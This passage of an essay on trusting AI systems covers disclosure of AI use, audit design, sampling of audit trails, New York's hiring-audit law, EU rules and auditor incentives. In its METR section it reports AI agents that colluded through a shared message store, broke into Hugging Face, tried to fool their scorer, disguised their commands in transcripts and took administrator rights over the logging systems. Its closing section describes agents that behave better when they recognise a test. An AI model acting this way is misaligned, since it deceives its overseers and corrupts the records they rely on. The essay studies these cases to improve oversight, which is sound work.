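Most participants in these experiments were paid to work online for less than an hour, and they had little to lose from a mistake beyond a small bonus. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited as online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Behaviour can also change with the setting. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, they opened sources in 63.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment.

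The systems in many of the experiments were also wrong much more often than a hospital would accept. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure how people respond to them, but someone who sees an error every few minutes is likely to stay more alert than someone who sees one a month. A 20-minute experiment also can't show whether a physician eventually learns which explanations to ignore or stops reading explanations altogether.

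Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested. Kim and colleagues collected answers mostly from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and the hiring experiment used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The numbers could easily be different with current models, whose errors are probably rarer and harder to spot. People's tendency to accept a good-sounding argument seems less likely to change, since Bansal and colleagues found it with much simpler systems.

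### Telling other people that one has used AI

Transparency can also affect trust in the person who uses the system. In all 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not. Those disclosing it included professors, managers, analysts and designers. The effect persisted when disclosure was compulsory and when it was worded differently. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do such work.

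Some loss of trust may be reasonable, since a professor's use of AI to grade an essay could be evidence about how carefully she read it. But if many people who say nothing about AI also use it, others will distrust the users who disclose it and keep trusting those who don't, which makes trust less calibrated. This also rewards people for hiding their use of AI, at least until someone finds out. In one of the experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

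The physician faces this problem when she tells her patient that a system contributed to his diagnosis. He may trust her less for saying so, even if the system has made the diagnosis more likely to be right. She could tell him how often the system has been right about patients like him and what she checked herself. That would give him a better basis for judgment than the word "AI", but the experiments do not show whether it would restore his trust.

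## Audits: relying on someone else's inspection

If the physician wants to tell her patient how often the system has been right about people like him, she has to get the figure from someone else, because she can't test the system on thousands of scans herself. The vendor could provide it, but profits if the figure is good. An auditor has the time, skill and access to examine the system, and reports to people who lack them. In Hardwig's formula, the auditor is C, the person better placed than a layperson to judge whether someone else's reasons are good.

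*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards. It distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. Outsiders can audit a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its developers kept the training data, test results and logs. A company can also publish a great deal about a system without providing anything outsiders can check.

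An audit can draw on facts that a company will not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most advanced AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A vendor might let an auditor read its training records under a confidentiality agreement, and the physician would learn only the auditor's conclusions. Investors have long relied on financial auditors in the same way. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and stand to gain from more auditing.

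### What an audit report has to contain

A vendor may advertise that its system "passed an independent audit". This tells the physician almost nothing, since the auditor might have checked only that the company stores its data securely. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warns that such claims are hard to verify and may do more harm than good by giving people a false sense of security. To use an audit, the physician needs to know six things about it:

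- **The claim.** "The system detects at least 90 per cent of pneumonias in adults" is a claim that an auditor can test. "The system is safe" is not.
- **The criteria.** The report should state how the auditor decided who really had pneumonia, and what result would have counted as a failure.
- **The access.** An auditor who chose the test scans herself could find faults that one who received them from the vendor could not.
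- **The version.** The results apply to the model, threshold and settings that the auditor tested.
- **The money.** The reader should know who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same company.
- **The gaps.** If nobody tested the system on children, the report should say so, because readers will otherwise tend to assume that somebody did.

An auditor's findings can be true even if she discloses an interest. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI, and he states that AstraZeneca funded his research. Readers who know this can check his favourable conclusions more carefully.

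Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. The physician's hospital might treat an audit as valid only until the vendor retrains the model or the hospital buys a new make of scanner. This would help with update opacity, since users would learn from an expired audit that what they knew about the system might no longer be true.

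### How much the auditor can see

What an auditor can find depends on what the company lets her examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the physician's system.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see the outputs | A diagnosis that changes with the patient's name |
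| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Diagnoses that the system barely preferred to the alternatives |
| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain a copy | A strong internal response to the make of scanner |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, internal test results and other records | Patients who appear in both the training data and the test data |

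As far as Casper and colleagues knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI systems had been limited to black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and an auditor can collect them without knowing how it works. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because a vendor could give the auditor a different version from the one hospitals use, or the system could behave differently when tested.

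Casper and colleagues object that no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions. Estimating an ordinary error rate requires the modest assumption that future patients will resemble those in the test. But that assumption doesn't cover very rare failures or inputs designed to cause a failure. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a scan would most alter the diagnosis, which is much faster than trying changes at random.

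White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues discuss a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only try examples and see whether the answers look slanted. A white-box auditor can train a second program to predict the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If no program could do this, the chatbot probably wouldn't be tailoring its answers. But the auditor's program may fail only because it was poorly trained, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still imperfect.

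Records may be more useful to the physician than weights. For example, an auditor who knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the training data could have seen the danger in the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

Developers worry that their models will leak if auditors get deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or submit analyses to run on the company's computers, so that the model never leaves. They point out that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already work inside nuclear facilities, where leaks could be at least as serious.

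How convincing an audit is depends on more than access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. Level 1 describes the best current audits. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived her about something important. A user who reads a current audit therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

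### Audit trails and samples

An audit trail is a record, made at the time, of what a system did and what people did to it. For each diagnosis, the hospital's trail might contain the time, the scan, the software version, the threshold, the output and whether a physician overruled it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on requirements for such trails in safety-critical uses of AI. An auditor needs the trail to find out how a system behaved in the past, because testing it only shows how it behaves now.

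Auditors can't read every entry, so they take samples. Suppose the hospital's AI agent must open every document in a patient's record before it writes a summary, and it breaks this rule in 2 per cent of its runs. Each randomly chosen run has a 98 per cent chance of following the rule, so the probability that a sample of n runs contains no violations is 0.98ⁿ. This is about 13 per cent for 100 runs and about 5 per cent for 150. The table also shows the figures for rarer violations.

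| Runs in the sample | Chance that all look clean if 2% break the rule | If 1% do | If 0.1% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 150 | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 74% |

An auditor who finds 150 clean runs can be fairly confident that the agent breaks the rule in less than 2 per cent of runs, but she has learned very little about whether it does so once in a thousand. If a single violation could kill a patient, she should not rely on a small random sample. She could write a program that searches the whole trail for runs in which the agent left a document unopened, then review those cases herself.

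The calculation assumes that the log is complete. Suppose the agent made 10,000 runs and broke the rule in 200, but 100 of those 200 are missing from the log. Violations then make up only 1 per cent of the remaining runs, and a sample of 150 will look clean 22 per cent of the time instead of 5. The chance is about the same if the log is complete but the auditor recognises only half of the violations she reads. She would then have to read about 300 runs to reach the confidence that 150 should have given her.

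The auditor must also choose the sample herself, after the runs are over. If the vendor chooses it, the vendor could pick 150 clean runs and leave out the faulty ones, so the sample may say little about the remaining runs.

### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and post a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

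These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the researchers attributed the low rate partly to employers' broad discretion to decide whether the law covers them. A job applicant can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Even the reports that existed were often hard to find.

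The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. In one group of 32 companies, the department had found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

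When employers do publish an audit, it only compares how often the tool selects applicants from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of white applicants and 28 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But a tool that selected applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group, and it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) studied 44 published reports covering 116 audits, and note that some of the auditors themselves say the audits are not holistic evaluations of the tools.

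An applicant who reads such a report learns something useful about one kind of bias, but not whether the tool can identify good workers.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually good evidence of what outsiders can learn from a company's records, though it is not quite an audit because it does not measure OpenAI against a standard.

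OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and some of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave one another messages in a software store they all used, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' answers would have revealed very little of this. Because the investigators could read the agents' commands and reasoning, they could also look for a motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

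A random sample might well have exposed the attack. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but if there were 35,000, the 700 attackers made up 2 per cent of them. A random sample of 150 transcripts would then have included at least one from an attacker about 95 per cent of the time, although the reader would still have had to notice the attack in a transcript that could run to millions of words.

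The investigators' first two visits show how much an audit depends on who selects the records. They worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. They had already seen some of these. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report.

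METR also tested whether its records were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that its records contained a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity. The hospital's auditor could use the same method, picking diagnoses from patients' notes and checking whether each one appears in the system's log.

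It was harder to establish that the records were genuine. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had run one command and made it look like another. The cases that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but its automated search missed some cases. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message store, agents had also gained administrator rights over computers that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out. A company should therefore keep its audit trail where the audited system cannot reach it.

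The three investigators had too much material to read in six days, so they had other AI agents analyse most of it. METR warns that these agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators were also relying on a model they were investigating. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

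The terms of the investigation are clear because METR published them.

| What a reader should ask | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What did the investigators try to establish? | The answers to seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| What were the criteria? | None, since the report describes what happened and does not grade it |
| What could they see? | About 1,300 transcripts and the messages; they also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model |
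| Which dates did they cover? | 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000 |
| What did they not examine? | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, later break-ins, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |

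OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the report also covers what happened before and after the attack. But METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so METR's work is independent evidence about only the attack itself.

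Some readers thought even this overstated the investigators' independence. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, one argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can remove passages and decline to invite the investigators next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let them return twice when their access proved inadequate. METR concedes part of the objection. It says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its judgements during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

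OpenAI's right to remove passages affects what a reader can infer from the report's omissions more than it affects the report's claims. Deleting a passage can make the remaining text misleading, but it can't make it false. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A reader can therefore put considerable weight on the finding that 700 agents took part, and much less on the absence of any finding about OpenAI's safeguards, which the investigators had agreed not to examine.

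Companies can choose not to invite anyone. A few weeks before the report appeared, METR had called on them to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR would ideally like independent researchers to carry out these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What European law requires

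Under the EU's AI Act, developers will have to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Verma and colleagues explain that for some systems, a notified body must confirm this. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to examine the developer's documents and procedures and, where necessary, test the system. For many other systems, the developer makes the assessment itself. The EU has postponed most of these duties until at least December 2027.

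Notified bodies already inspect medical devices, but they can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The inspectors examined its procedures and paperwork, which were in order, but did not test the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence of a problem.

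An auditor of the physician's system could make the same mistake by reading the vendor's description of its software tests without ever running the software on a scan.

### Who audits the auditors

If the physician needs an auditor before she can rely on the vendor, she may seem to need someone to audit the auditor too, and so on forever. New York already has several of these layers. Auditors check the tools, a city department checks that employers publish the audits, and the state Comptroller checked the department. Brundage and colleagues propose another layer for AI companies, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

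The regress isn't a serious problem, because each layer only has to make an undetected fault less likely. A layer can be useful even if the one above it is uncertain. Suppose that one system in five has a serious fault, that sound systems always pass, and that a careful auditor catches 90 per cent of faults while a careless one passes everything. The table shows how likely a system that passes is to have a fault.

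| Chance that the auditor is careless | Chance of a fault after the system passes |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 8.5% |
| 5%, because someone checks auditors | 3.5% |
| 1%, because someone checks the checkers | 2.7% |
| 0% | 2.4% |

The first check on auditors more than halves the remaining risk, but the next makes little difference, and even an infinite series of checks could not reduce the risk below 2.4 per cent. After the first check, the hospital would do better to pay for a more thorough audit than for another layer of supervision. The chain can also end in direct evidence about the system. If the auditor publishes the test cases, a rival can repeat the test, and if the hospital follows up its patients, it will eventually see from the results whether a system should have failed the audit.

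This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the vendor pays the auditor and auditors' fees fund the body that supervises them, everyone in the chain has a reason to overlook the same fault. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with auditors who measured factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal arrangement, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

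Measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging an AI system, and the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. But none of the changes is specific to pollution. Hospitals, for example, could pay into a fund that assigns an auditor to each diagnostic system, so that vendors couldn't choose lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for rules to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

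### When auditing distorts the work

Even an honest audit may examine the wrong thing. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that many of the audits then spreading through British public life were rituals that reassured people more than they informed them. Auditors often cannot judge the quality of teaching or nursing directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality, which leaves records they can check. Organisations respond by producing the records auditors look for. Power described auditing, in a phrase that Verma and colleagues quote, as "an active process of making things auditable". The breast implant case fits his account closely, and so would an AI company that kept full records of its risk committees' meetings but never tested its model.

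This is an objection to audits that check only paperwork. An auditor can find out whether the controls work by planting errors in test records, drawing her own sample of runs or repeating the vendor's measurements. These tests cost more than reading documents, so Power's argument also suggests that auditors will tend to avoid them unless someone insists.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that targets and detailed reporting distract the professionals being audited from the proper aims of their work and often make them answerable to regulators rather than to the public. For example, a hospital might count how often its physicians overrule the diagnostic system and require a written reason each time. The count would be easy to audit, but a busy physician might accept doubtful diagnoses to avoid the paperwork.

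O'Neill wanted professionals to be held to what she called intelligent accountability, in which they give an account of their work to people with the time and experience to assess it, and institutions keep some freedom to govern themselves. In the hospital, an experienced radiologist could review a random sample of the physician's cases, including those where she accepted the system's diagnosis, and discuss the doubtful ones with her. This would take longer than counting forms and wouldn't produce a simple score, but it would be more likely to show whether the physician overrules the system at the right times.

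Nguyen, who described trust as an unquestioning attitude, takes the worry further in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may deceive it by inventing reasons it will accept, or they may do only what they can justify to it, which makes them worse at their jobs. The physician who recognised sepsis because the patient looked wrong could say that his heart rate worried her, or she could wait until a test gave her a reason she could write down. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he sees a trade-off rather than a case for secrecy.

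His argument is stronger against publishing everything than against auditing. The physician could explain her hunch to another experienced physician, who would know what "looked wrong" means and could ask about her previous hunches. An expert auditor can therefore examine work that the public cannot follow, and with less distortion. But the public must then trust a small group of people who trained together and may share the same blind spots, as surgeons did about radical mastectomy. Comparing the experts' judgements with what later happened to patients is one of the few checks that outsiders can understand without distorting the experts' reasons.

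### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system can also adapt to an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but an AI agent may adapt to a test without anyone intending it. The agents OpenAI tested had read the paper describing ExploitGym, worked out what they thought the scorer would look for, and spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

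This kind of behaviour would make an audit misleading. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises four tests out of five. It would then break the rule in only 0.4 per cent of test runs. An auditor who runs 150 tests would have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no violations, compared with 5 per cent if the agent behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary runs. An auditor who saw none would probably conclude that the agent is much safer than it is.

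White-box access might help if the auditor could find and suppress the internal activity that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, but methods for doing this are still immature. Making tests more realistic also helps, although a more capable system may detect smaller differences between tests and ordinary use. The Volkswagen fraud came to light after researchers measured emissions from cars on ordinary roads, and an auditor can do something similar with an audit trail. If she randomly samples last month's real diagnoses, the system could not have predicted, when it made them, which ones she would choose.
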